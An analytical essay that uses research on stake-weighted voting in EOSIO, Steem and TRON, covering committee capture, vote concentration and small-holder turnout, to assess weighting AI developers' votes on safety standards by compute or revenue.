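# Stake-weighted blockchain voting as a precedent for weighting AI developers' votes on safety standards by compute or market share

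## What are stake-weighted votes, and what is the counterpart for AI developers?

Stake-weighted voting gives each voter a say in proportion to how much of some asset they hold. Shareholders in most companies vote this way, as do the users of several blockchains, whose coin-weighted votes elect the people in charge of the network. Few other cases of voting by wealth have left as complete a record as these blockchain elections, because every vote is on a public ledger. Researchers can use it to reconstruct an election day by day and see who decided the outcome.

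The record of blockchain voting is relevant to AI because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to write safety standards for the most capable AI models, and its members will need a way to settle disagreements. The body could give developers equal votes, or votes in proportion to their size, measured by computing power or revenue. Blockchain users have used something close to the second option for years, with money at risk.

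### Delegated proof of stake

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, with copies kept by many computers that have different owners. The computers add new entries in batches called blocks and tie each block to the one before it, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Since no single owner runs the network, it needs a rule for who writes the next block. Bitcoin lets any computer compete for the job by using computing power, which is slow because a very large network has to reach agreement each time. Delegated proof of stake (DPoS), a design from 2014, gives the job to a small elected committee.

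*Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Xu and Duan, 2023) divides the voting process into three steps. The first is staking, which the paper calls freezing. A holder locks up some tokens (the tradable coins that the chain records) and receives voting power in proportion to the number locked. The lock is meant to give voters a reason to choose candidates who will be good for the network, since they cannot sell immediately.

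On EOSIO, a blockchain its developers intended as a general platform for applications, each token holder can vote for up to 30 candidates. Holders who don't want to follow the candidates can lend their voting weight to a proxy, another account that votes for them. The 21 candidates with the most weight behind them form the committee until the next election.

Once elected, the committee's members, called block producers, take turns adding blocks and vote on proposals to change how the chain works. Wealth affects who is elected, but in the formal count each member has one vote, regardless of how much voting weight they were elected with. A proposal needs 15 approvals out of 21.

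The outcome depends heavily on how the second step treats a holder's weight when the holder backs several candidates. EOSIO uses approval voting, in which every candidate receives the holder's full weight. TRON, a younger chain with many financial applications, uses cumulative voting, in which the holder must divide a fixed weight among the candidates. Suppose one holder stakes 60 tokens and everybody else together stakes 40, with 21 seats to fill. Under approval voting, the large holder can give 60 votes to each of 21 candidates and take every seat, because no rival can get more than 40. Under cumulative voting, if the others coordinate perfectly, they can put 5 tokens behind each of eight candidates. The large holder can then win at most 13 seats, at about 4.6 tokens apiece, which is too few to pass a proposal that needs 15 approvals.

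Li and colleagues describe the extreme case under EOSIO's rules. A wealthy newcomer votes for the candidates ranked 31st to 51st, and all 21 sitting members lose their seats at the next count.

The three chains studied also differ in their thresholds. Steem, the third, hosts social applications, the best known of which is a blogging site that pays popular authors in tokens. The last column below is calculated from the others by subtraction.

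| Chain | Name for committee members | Candidates a holder may back | Weight each candidate receives | Seats | Approvals to pass a proposal | Refusals that block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOSIO | Block producers | 30 | Holder's full weight | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Steem | Witnesses | 30 | Holder's full weight | 21 | 17 | 5 |
| TRON | Super representatives | 30 | A share of the holder's weight | 27 | 19 | 9 |

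### What the committee can do

Block producers have far more power than their title suggests. Some of their decisions are routine, such as setting the fee for opening an account or switching a feature on or off. But a committee of block producers can also block a particular user, reverse confirmed transactions, and replace an account's private key. A private key is the secret number an owner uses to authorise payments, so whoever has it controls the coins. If it is stolen, the owner has no bank to turn to for help.

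In 2018 an EOSIO user lost control of his account in this way and asked the EOSIO community for help. According to Li and colleagues, the chain's governors then approved a proposal to alter private keys, the first they had ever passed. The outcome looks just on these facts, but with the same 15 approvals the governors could give anyone control of any account. They were in effect acting as a court in a property dispute. Once they had voted, nobody needed to persuade, sue or fine the losing side, because changing the ledger is enough to transfer control of an account.

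An election on a DPoS chain is a contest over other people's property as well as technical settings, so a large holder has a strong reason to want control. No standards body has that direct power. For an AI safety standard to have any effect, companies have to follow it, and somebody has to act when they don't.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for an AI standards body goes back at least to June 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked at the G7 summit in Évian for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies (Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026). In July he proposed an American organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the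 United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that industry and the administration "could soon converge" on a regulator of this type.

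The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and had drafted an executive order, but the effort then stopped. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives a compatible explanation, that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government took further action.

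The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, where "frontier" means the most capable models available at a given time.

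Its planned work has four parts:

- support for outside testing of models before their release
- rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- an agreed meaning for the safety promises that the labs have already made voluntarily
- a system for certifying independent auditors

The working group has also not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the centre in the US Commerce Department that already does some of it. Nobody has set out what the Authority could do to a developer that ignored a standard. Membership is unsettled too, and this gap matters most for the question of votes. 李 reports that the Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, but they could come under the standards later if their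 models grow capable enough. A firm might therefore have to follow rules it had no part in writing.

Some competitors already object on this ground. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted the need for guardrails but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate". Cohere has an obvious commercial interest in making this complaint, but a voting rule does settle those questions. Zuckerberg also opposed the industry's own version and reportedly advised President Trump against it, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

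While the three companies worked on their plan, governments collected voluntary pledges from many of the same firms. On 29 September Trump announced an accord with AI executives and told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta and Nvidia signed this voluntary pledge after their chief executives had opposed a new regulator.

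Britain has taken a similar route. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the AI Security Institute, the government's institute for testing AI, would work with developers on practices that might later inform formal standards, and disclaimed any wish to mandate them. Most recently, at the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, a list of ten general principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Pledges like these need no voting rule, because each company signs for itself. The Authority would need a voting rule as soon as its members disagreed about a standard, and its launch window was still open in early December 2026.

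### Votes in proportion to compute or revenue

Nothing in 李's account indicates how the Authority's members would vote. Weighting votes by size is a hypothetical and shouldn't be read as the three companies' plan. It is a natural one to consider because the founders are among the largest firms in the field, industry would probably pay most of the costs, and members who pay more often expect more say.

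The rule comes in two versions. Under compute-weighted voting, a developer's weight is its share of the members' combined compute, meaning the computing capacity that they use to train and run AI models. If member *i* has compute *c<sub>i</sub>* and there are *n* members, its weight is

*w<sub>i</sub>* = *c<sub>i</sub>* / (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c<sub>n</sub>*).

Revenue-weighted voting uses each member's AI revenue instead of its compute, so a member's weight is its market share among the members. In both versions, a standard passes when the weights of the members in favour add up to a quota fixed in advance, such as more than half. With equal votes, each of the *n* members would have a weight of 1/*n*.

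Choosing between compute and revenue as the measure can matter as much as choosing to weight votes at all. Suppose four hypothetical developers vote on a standard that needs more than 50 percent of the votes to pass. Developer A has 50 percent of the compute but only 20 percent of the revenue. B has 25 percent of the compute and 40 percent of the revenue, C has 15 and 30, and D has 10 and 10. If votes are weighted by compute, nothing passes without A, because the other three together have exactly 50 percent, while A needs the support of only one of them. If votes are weighted by revenue, A loses this veto because B and C can pass a standard together.

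In the comparison with DPoS, AI developers correspond to token holders, and their compute or revenue corresponds to staked tokens. The two systems differ in at least two ways. To vote, token holders must give up the ability to sell their staked tokens for a while, whereas developers would keep using their compute and spending their revenue as before. Token holders also elect a committee that makes the decisions. Developers could likewise elect a board, but under the simplest version of the rule they would vote on the standards directly.

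Direct voting can protect a minority better than electing a committee does. EOSIO requires approval from 15 of 21 committee members, or 71 percent, but a holder with 60 percent of the staked tokens can fill all 21 seats and then collect all 21 approvals. If AI developers voted directly under the same 71 percent quota, a member with 60 percent of the weight could block every standard but could not pass one alone. Evidence from blockchain elections therefore cannot be applied directly to a standards body, even where the members' shares are similar.

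A critic who cites delegated proof of stake (DPoS) as a warning against size-weighted votes for AI developers is making three separate claims, and some could easily be true while others are false. The first claim is that the largest members would decide the outcomes. Blockchains provide direct evidence of how often a single large holder changes an election, but they have thousands of voters. In a body of perhaps a dozen firms, the result depends much more on which coalitions can reach the quota. The second claim is that small members would participate less than large ones. That may be true of people who have a few coins and little to gain from studying 30 candidates, but may not be true of a company whose products the standards would govern. The third claim is that an AI body would lack the checks that blockchain users have. Anyone can look up a token holder's weight and votes, and users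 who lose a vote can sell their tokens or copy the software and start a rival chain. A developer's compute and revenue are partly private, and a developer that leaves a standards body may still be subject to its standards.

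## How far do large token holders decide elections?

Of the three claims against size-weighted votes, the one with the most direct evidence is that large members decide the outcomes. Between 2018 and 2020, a small fraction of voters on EOSIO and Steem held most of the voting weight, and mostly the same producers kept winning. But until one buyer took over Steem in March 2020, no single voter's ballot changed the outcome for more than about a fifth of the seats on EOSIO, Steem or TRON. The number of seats a holding can win also depends on the ballot rule, which an AI standards body could choose.

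### Voters, candidates and seats on EOSIO

*Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs EOSIO's elections from 135 million blocks, covering June 2018 to August 2020. At the end of that period, the richest 5 percent of voters held more than 95 percent of all voters' staked tokens. Of the 615 accounts that registered as candidates, 602 received votes, but only 62 became block producers. The top tenth of candidates received more than 95 percent of the voting weight.

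Neither percentage proves that a small group controlled the chain. The richest 5 percent comprised 2,723 accounts. Liu and colleagues also credit a proxy with the tokens of everyone it votes for, so some of this concentration comes from small holders who delegated their votes. Votes would probably have gathered on a few dozen candidates even if every voter had held the same number of tokens, because there were only 21 seats and each voter could back at most 30 candidates.

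The low turnover of producers is harder to dismiss. EOSIO can replace members of the producer committee after every round of block production, about once a minute, yet only around 25 accounts held a seat in a typical month. About ten producers served for more than 600 of the roughly 790 days studied, and the committee changed little after September 2019.

Liu and colleagues suggest that producers entrench themselves with their pay. The chain rewards them in tokens, and a producer who stays long enough can become one of the largest holders, which makes it very hard to vote that producer out. A rule meant to keep voters alert may help incumbents too. The weight of a vote on EOSIO is

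weight = 10,000 × *stake* × 2<sup>*w*/52</sup>,

where *w* is the number of whole weeks between the start of 2000 and the day the holder last voted. A holder who renews a vote today gets twice the weight of an equally rich holder who last voted a year ago, and sitting producers have more reason than anyone to renew on time.

Long service could also mean that voters were satisfied, since a producer that keeps its servers running and makes its blocks on time is a sensible choice for re-election. Days in office alone don't show whether a producer stayed because voters were satisfied or because it was entrenched.

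Block.one, the company that launched EOSIO, did not vote in most of these elections. It announced only in April 2020 that it would begin voting for producers, according to CoinDesk's *Block.one Plans to Start Voting on EOS, the Blockchain It Birthed* (2020). In December 2021 it planned to transfer the tokens it had received as founder, about 6 percent of the total supply, to another company. The producers, whom the other holders had elected, adopted a proposal that stopped Block.one from controlling those tokens, as Li, Palanisamy and colleagues (2023) recount in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* A large holding therefore does not guarantee influence when 15 producers can agree to freeze it.

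### What one voter could change

Concentrated stake doesn't by itself tell us whether any one holder decided an election. Li and colleagues tested this directly for EOSIO, Steem and TRON. For each day from August 2018 to July 2020 they reconstructed the election, deleted one voter's votes, recounted, and noted how many committee members would have lost their seats. They did this for each voter in turn. The largest number they found, divided by the size of the committee, is what they call the personal impact index:

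*PII* = max<sub>*i*</sub> |*W* \ *W*<sub>−*i*</sub>| / *n*.

Here *W* is the set of winners, *W*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the set of winners without voter *i*'s votes, and *n* is the number of seats. Suppose voters elect A, B, C and D to a four-seat committee, but would have elected A, B, G and H without one voter's votes. That voter changes two of the four seats, so the index is 0.5 if no other voter changes more.

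Before February 2020, the index never rose above about 0.2 on any of the three chains. On EOSIO it peaked in November 2018, declined gradually and was low from November 2019. On TRON it began low, jumped in November 2019 and stayed high. Steem's index was high throughout this period, then rose to nearly 1 in March 2020, when the buyer's votes replaced almost the whole committee.

An index of 0.2 means that about four seats out of 21, or five out of TRON's 27, change hands when the votes are recounted without one voter. That is a lot of influence for a single voter, since Li, Palanisamy and colleagues count more than 56,000 voters on EOSIO, 67,000 on Steem and 115,000 on TRON. But it is far from control, because on all three chains that many members are too few to pass or block a proposal. The seats that change hands are the marginal ones, and the other four-fifths of the committee would have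 won without that voter. Helping someone win a seat also doesn't give a voter the right to tell them how to use it.

In other respects the index is too low, because Li and colleagues remove voters one at a time, which misses what a group could do together. Suppose two holders have 30 tokens each and back the same 21 candidates under approval voting, while everyone else has 25 tokens in total and backs a rival slate. If only one of the two is removed, their slate still wins by 30 to 25, so each has an impact of zero. Removing both changes all 21 seats, so the pair controls the entire committee even though the index is 0.

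One owner can also vote through several accounts. Liu and colleagues compared the monthly ballots of EOSIO's 2,723 largest voters and found 88 groups, totaling 293 voters, whose members made nearly identical choices over two years. In most groups, one account had created the members, which suggests a single owner. Removing one of these accounts would leave the owner's other votes in place.

The index also depends on how people vote, and a large holder may not be trying to win as many seats as it could. In September 2019 a wallet attributed to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance cast nearly 12 billion votes for Binance's own candidate on TRON. This gave the candidate over 59 percent of the votes, according to The Block's *Binance adds staking support for TRON* (2019). Because the wallet voted for only one candidate, removing its votes could change at most one of the 27 seats, an impact of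 less than 0.04. If its owner had spread the same votes over 19 candidates, each would have received about 630 million.

Li, Palanisamy and colleagues measure this potential more closely. Their takeover risk index is the smallest number of top voters whose combined weight could fill the seats needed to pass proposals. It fell to one on TRON in October 2019, presumably because of the Binance wallet. A single voter could have taken over the chain that month, even though the personal impact index was still low.

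### Whose votes elected Steem's committee

Steem's top 20 witnesses, the elected committee that produced most of its blocks, shared that work almost equally. In *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains*, Li and Palanisamy (2020) collected 892,426 blocks, about a month's production, and found that the top 20 made 94.6 percent of them, roughly 42,000 each, with very little variation. But block counts alone don't show who holds power, because witnesses keep their seats only as long as voters support them. Li and Palanisamy therefore reassigned the blocks to the stakeholders who had elected the witnesses.

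The study added each account's own stake to the stake of any accounts that had named it as their proxy. It then multiplied this sum by the number of witnesses the account backed, to reflect approval voting. An account with 100 tokens that backs 20 witnesses casts 2,000 votes in total, while an account with the same stake that backs one witness casts 100. Finally, the study divided the month's blocks among the accounts in proportion to these totals. One stakeholder was credited with about 20 percent of the blocks and another with about 10 percent.

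This method divides credit for blocks among stakeholders without testing whose votes changed the result. A stakeholder credited with a fifth of the blocks might not have changed any seats, if the same witnesses would have won anyway. The method does show that a committee can depend on a few stakeholders even when its members produce similar numbers of blocks, which a count of seats or blocks would miss.

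Many of Steem's wealthiest accounts did not vote. The ten largest owned 48.5 percent of the stake, but only seven of the 30 largest owners were also among the 30 accounts with the most voting weight. (Some may have voted through a separate account.) Only 12 of the 30 heaviest voters used all 30 of their votes. Li and Palanisamy therefore measured concentration in an election where much of the largest holders' stake went unused, and it could have been considerably higher if those holders had voted in full.

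Their comparison with Bitcoin is useful here because computing power, rather than stake, determines who writes Bitcoin's blocks. In the same month, the four largest mining pools made 57.9 percent of Bitcoin's blocks. A pool is a group of computer owners who combine their machines and share the income. To compare the two chains, Li and Palanisamy used Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*,

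where *p<sub>i</sub>* is a participant's share of the blocks. *H* is higher when there are more participants or their shares are more even. Among the top 10 and the top 20 participants, Steem's stakeholders had lower entropy than Bitcoin's miners, but among the top 30 they had higher entropy. Steem was more top-heavy, in other words, but had more participants of moderate size below the leaders. Allocating influence by compute did not avoid concentration either.

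### How the ballot rule multiplies a lead

Under approval voting, a bloc can take every seat with much less than half of the stake. If three blocs hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake, and each backs its own slate of 21 candidates for 21 seats, the largest bloc wins all of them.

| Weight of bloc (%) | Seats under approval voting | Seats under cumulative voting | Weight behind each winner, cumulative voting (%) |
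|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21 | 9 | 4.44 |
| 35 | 0 | 7 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5.00 |

With approval voting, each of the largest bloc's 21 candidates receives 40 percent of the voting weight and no rival receives more than 35 percent, so a five-point lead wins the whole committee. With cumulative voting, each bloc has to decide how many candidates to divide its weight among. If the 35 percent bloc tried for an eighth seat, each of its candidates would receive only 4.375 percent, less than the 4.44 percent for each of the largest bloc's nine, and it would still win seven seats. The other blocs can't gain by spreading their weight more thinly either.

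Approval voting doesn't always favor the largest bloc. If the two smaller blocs, which together hold 60 percent, agree on a joint slate, they take all 21 seats. The seats go to whichever coalition is largest at the time of the vote, however small its margin.

Giving blocs seats in proportion to their weight doesn't guarantee them proportional power. If a proposal needs 15 approvals, as on EOSIO, the blocs with nine and seven seats can pass it together. The bloc with five seats has a quarter of the weight and nearly a quarter of the seats, but its votes never make a difference, because joining either of the other blocs produces at most 14 approvals.

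Li, Palanisamy and colleagues calculated how much voting weight an attacker needs against organised defenders under different ballot rules. On EOSIO the attacker needs 15 seats, while the defenders need only seven to block any decision. Under cumulative voting, the defenders can concentrate their weight on seven candidates while the attacker must spread weight over 15, so the attacker needs 15/7, or about 2.14, times the defenders' weight. EOSIO instead lets each voter give full weight to 30 candidates, so neither side has to divide its weight and the attacker only has to match the defenders. Cutting the ballot from 30 votes to seven would restore the 2.14 ratio while keeping approval voting.

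Cumulative voting can lose its advantage when ordinary voters aren't organised. Suppose all the ordinary voters on EOSIO back the same 30 candidates. Under approval voting, each candidate has the voters' full weight, and an attacker has to match it. Under cumulative voting, if the voters divide their weight evenly, each candidate has one-thirtieth of it, so an attacker with half the voters' total weight can win 15 seats.

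The rule that best protected against a takeover also varied by blockchain when Li, Palanisamy and colleagues applied different rules to voters' real choices. On EOSIO, whose voters had the most varied preferences, approval voting with 30 votes gave the most protection and cumulative voting generally gave the least. On TRON, where many voters backed just one candidate, cumulative voting was among the best options. On Steem, approval voting with a single vote each gave the most protection. These simulations had to assume how people would vote under rules they had never used, for example that voters who lost some of their votes would drop their newest choices first. The ranking of rules is therefore less certain than the arithmetic for organised blocs.

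Few voters used the multiplying effect fully. Nearly half of EOSIO's voters backed fewer than five candidates, and more than half of Steem's backed fewer than three, so voters who filled in the whole ballot had an advantage.

### TRON and EOSIO's successor in 2026

Votes on TRON are much less concentrated on one candidate than they were in 2019 and early 2020. In February 2020 the leading candidate had more than seven times as many votes as the runner-up. By early June 2026 the ratio was 1.4, according to *Super Representatives*, Tronscan's public election results page. The leader had about 10 percent of the 45 billion votes. Binance's candidate, which had over 59 percent in 2019, was eighth with 4 percent.

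The rules have not changed in the meantime, so the spread of votes must have come from the voters' choices. TRON's developer guide, *Super Representatives*, still gives the number of seats as 27, and Tronscan's *Questions on the Super Representatives election* explains that each token still counts for only one candidate.

A seat is still very hard for outsiders to win, though. Tronscan listed 437 candidates in June, and the 27 committee members together had 97.7 percent of the votes. The lowest-ranked member had 711 million votes, and the 410 candidates without a seat had about 1.04 billion in total. To win a seat, an outsider would need about two-thirds as many votes as all the outsiders received together.

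Some members have held seats almost from the beginning. A member seated since the first block would have made about 3.1 million blocks by June 2026, and five of the 27 had made more than 2.8 million. Those five had missed at most 0.2 percent of the blocks assigned to them. Some seats have changed hands, since four members had made fewer than 800,000 blocks and so must have arrived fairly recently or spent long periods without a seat.

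A few accounts still supply most of the candidates' votes. The table below shows the breakdown for four committee members, taken from their Tronscan pages on 9 June 2026. The last column gives the combined figure for the four largest accounts.

| Committee member | Rank | Voters | Votes (millions) | Largest account's share | Four largest accounts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRONALLIANCE | 2 | 7,647 | 3,217 | 59.6% | 74.3% |
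| Binance Staking | 8 | 64,048 | 1,896 | 84.4% | 96.2% |
| Luganodes | 25 | 10,729 | 815 | 24.5% | 48.4% |
| Kiln | 26 | 4,149 | 815 | 34.6% | 78.2% |

Binance's candidate has by far the most voters of the four and depends the most on one account, a wallet that Tronscan labels as Binance's. Without that wallet, the candidate would have fewer than 300 million votes and would probably lose its seat. Luganodes, a staking company, has a broader base, so not every candidate depends heavily on one account.

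TRONALLIANCE gets most of its votes from Staked TRX Token, a contract (a program on the blockchain) that pools staked tokens. According to Tronscan's list of the largest accounts for 5 June, the contract had 9.59 billion tokens staked, about 21 percent of all the votes on TRON. Without the contract's support, TRONALLIANCE would still have 1.3 billion votes, easily enough to keep its seat, so this seat would not change in the recount used for the personal impact index.

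The contract could have a larger effect. If whoever directs its votes divided them among nine new candidates, each would receive about 1.07 billion, more than the member in 18th place had, and all nine would win seats. Nine members can block any proposal if TRON's approval threshold has not changed. In June, however, the contract's votes were supporting at least one long-serving member instead of new candidates.

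Ownership may be more concentrated than the accounts suggest. Molly White reported in her newsletter that Justin Sun, TRON's founder, owned 63 percent of the TRX tokens in circulation. The figure came from information Sun gave Bloomberg, which he later sued for publishing details of his fortune. If he still owned that share in June 2026, everyone else owned about 35 billion tokens. There were 45 billion votes, so at least 10 billion would have come from Sun's tokens, even if every other holder had staked everything.

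EOSIO's main network, long known as EOS, is now called Vaulta. It is unclear whether its votes are more or less concentrated than before, because nobody appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' count there. Vaulta's *Block Producers* describes the same ballot and number of seats as before. At least one early producer no longer has a seat, though this is little evidence about the other 20 seats. EOS Nation, which runs automatic checks on candidates, listed argentinaeos, among the best-known producers in 2018, in 64th place in March 2026.

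Vaulta's elected producers have a bigger role. After the head of the network's foundation resigned in October 2025, they took over its leadership, as Cesaro (2025) reports in *Vaulta's Next Chapter*. They also approved a trust to receive and manage network assets. The trust was formed in Texas in February 2026, according to EOS Eyes' *EOS Multisig Proposals*. Cesaro describes the change of leadership as a transfer of authority to the community, but how true that is depends on who holds the tokens that elect the producers.

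Concentrated votes are common in other token-based organisations. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions by token votes recorded on a blockchain. In the 52 with usable data, the largest delegate had 45 percent of the delegated votes on average, and in the median DAO two delegates were enough for a majority. These figures measure how many votes delegates could cast, and don't show that the top two ever voted together. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto et al., 2026) reviews earlier research on DPoS and cites a similar conclusion, that delegation leaves control with a few active participants.

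### Electing a board or voting on standards

The figures for the richest 5 percent have no equivalent in a body of a dozen AI developers, where 5 percent is less than one firm. The effect of the ballot rule carries over only if the developers elect a board. If three blocs held 40, 35 and 25 percent of the votes, and each could cast its full weight for every seat, the largest bloc could appoint the entire board. If the board then gave each member one vote, its decisions would appear to be made by equals, even though one bloc had chosen every member.

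Cumulative voting would probably work better for AI developers than it did in the EOSIO simulation, where it went badly because thousands of voters scattered their voting weight. A dozen companies can easily agree on how many candidates to back. They could also easily agree on joint slates, so approval voting would likely produce two rival coalitions, one of which would win every board seat.

AI developers on a standards board could become entrenched if they wrote standards that were costlier for small firms than for large ones. The large firms' share of revenue might then grow, and under revenue weighting their votes would grow with it. They would not receive new votes as pay, as EOSIO's producers in effect do.

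If developers vote directly on each standard, no bloc can win all the seats, because there are none, and a bloc's power depends on the share of votes needed to pass a standard. If passing takes more than half the votes, any two of the three blocs can pass a standard together. If it takes 71 percent, as in EOSIO, the two largest blocs must both agree, and the bloc with 25 percent is as powerless as it was with five of the 21 seats.

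## Do small holders vote less, and would small AI developers?

Small token holders seem to vote much less than large ones, and letting them delegate their votes has only partly closed the gap. In a group of a dozen AI developers, nearly all would probably vote, because every standard would affect their business. Participation is more likely to be unequal earlier, when members write the draft they later vote on.

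### Turnout on EOSIO

By August 2020, 1,739,839 accounts on EOSIO had staked tokens. Liu and colleagues found that only 84,668 of them, or 4.87 percent, had ever voted for a block producer. These voters' share of all staked tokens was much larger. It was "half or less" for a long time, and it was rising.

If voters held exactly half, the average voter had about 20 times the stake of the average non-voter, because 84,668 accounts owned as many tokens as the other 1,655,171 together. If voters instead held a fraction *s* of the staked tokens, the ratio of the two averages is

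ratio = (1,655,171 / 84,668) × *s* / (1 − *s*) ≈ 19.5 × *s* / (1 − *s*).

If voters held a third of the tokens, the average voter had about 10 times the stake of the average non-voter, or 6.5 times if they held a quarter. So voters had larger stakes on average even if together they held well under half of the tokens.

These averages don't represent typical accounts well, though, because the richest 5 percent of voters held nearly all of the voters' tokens. Even if voters held half of the stake, the other 95 percent probably had, on average, less than twice the stake of the average non-voter, so a few thousand very large voters account for most of the difference. A few large holders who didn't vote, such as Block.one, may also have raised the non-voters' average far above what most non-voters had.

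The number of accounts also differs from the number of people, because one person can open many accounts and an exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens in one. EOSIO users stake tokens to get computing time and bandwidth on the network instead of paying fees. Many of the 1.7 million accounts probably belonged to people who staked a few tokens to use an application and had no interest in who produced the blocks.

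Li and colleagues report much higher participation rates, but they define the rate as staked coins divided by total supply, whether or not those coins were used to vote. On EOSIO, the rate passed 40 percent by July 2020. On TRON it rose from around 40 percent to 60 percent, and on Steem it gradually fell to about 50 percent before the takeover. If 40 percent of EOSIO's tokens were staked and voters held half of those, about 20 percent of all tokens were used to vote. Li and colleagues conclude that almost half of the coins on the three chains were never used in elections. That estimate is probably too low, because many staked coins were never used to vote either.

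Turnout figures for DAOs, which also decide by token votes, depend on which tokens are counted. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) reports that the average proposal on Compound, a lending service that its token holders govern, drew votes from 33 percent of the tokens whose owners had activated their voting rights. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) reports that turnout on Compound and on Uniswap, a token exchange, averaged less than 10 percent of all tokens. The same study cites turnout of about 70 percent for shareholders of US companies, so voting in proportion to ownership doesn't always lead to low turnout.

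That study also gives more direct evidence of a participation gap than the EOSIO averages do. Delegates, the accounts that can cast votes on Compound and Uniswap, tended to vote more often if they had more tokens delegated to them. One large exception was Uniswap's second-largest delegate, which had almost 12.8 million tokens, all from a single address, and had never voted.

It is less clear how often the gap changes a result. On Polkadot, a blockchain whose token holders vote directly on proposals, votes count for more if the voter has more tokens or locks them up for longer. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) compared the weighted results of Polkadot referenda with what most of the accounts that voted directly chose. The two differed in about 17 percent of referenda. This comparison leaves out everyone who didn't vote, so we can't tell from it what would have happened if more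 small holders had voted.

### Why a small holder stays away

*Vote Delegation and Misbehavior* (2021) attributes low turnout on blockchains to the cost of voting. In the usual model, a holder votes when

*p* × *B* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the vote changes the outcome, *B* is what the holder gains from the better outcome, and *c* is the cost of voting, including the time it takes to learn about the candidates.

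Suppose a token is worth $1, every token would be worth 1 percent more under a good committee than under a bad one, and studying the candidates takes $50 worth of each holder's time. Suppose also that a holder's chance of changing the outcome is proportional to their stake.

| | Small holder | Large holder |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Gain from a good committee (*B*) | $1 | $10,000 |
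| Chance of changing the outcome (*p*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected gain from voting (*p* × *B*) | $0.00001 | $1,000 |
| Cost of voting (*c*) | $50 | $50 |

The large holder has 10,000 times as many tokens but expects to gain 100 million times as much from voting, because a larger stake raises both the chance of deciding the election and the benefit from deciding it. The small holder wouldn't vote even if certain to decide the election. Voting starts to pay at about 224,000 tokens. Even if studying the candidates cost only $1, voting would pay only above about 32,000 tokens, so making it cheaper helps less than one might expect.

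Some voters also pay a fee. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) found that casting a vote on Compound cost between $0.03 and $294.02, with a median of $1.48 and a mean of $7.88. The fee doesn't depend on how many tokens the voter has, so small holders pay the most per token. At the median fee, an account with a hundredth of a token would pay $148 per token. The median voter paid $6.69 per token, while the largest voters paid a tiny fraction of a cent.

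Fees can't be the main reason for low turnout everywhere, though. EOSIO doesn't charge transaction fees, and more than 95 percent of its stakeholders still never voted. The time needed to follow the candidates and the small chance of making any difference seem to matter more there.

The model predicts that practically no small holders vote, yet tens of thousands of EOSIO accounts did, presumably in many cases out of interest or loyalty. It also doesn't easily explain why some owners of large stakes never vote. I would use it to explain the general tendency, not to predict what a particular holder will do.

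### Did delegation widen participation?

The usual remedy for low turnout is delegation, which saves holders from studying every candidate or proposal. On EOSIO, 40,561 of the 84,668 voters used a proxy. Even if none of them would have voted without one, proxies raised turnout only from 2.5 percent of stakeholders to 4.9 percent.

Proxies had a much larger effect on who controlled the votes. After May 2019, nearly 70 percent of EOSIO's voting weight went through them, although only 924 accounts had ever received votes from others. Small holders can't have supplied most of this weight. Just under half of the voters used proxies, so on average they had more weight than those who voted directly. (Part of the difference may come from the rule that gives recent votes more weight, if proxies renewed their votes more often.)

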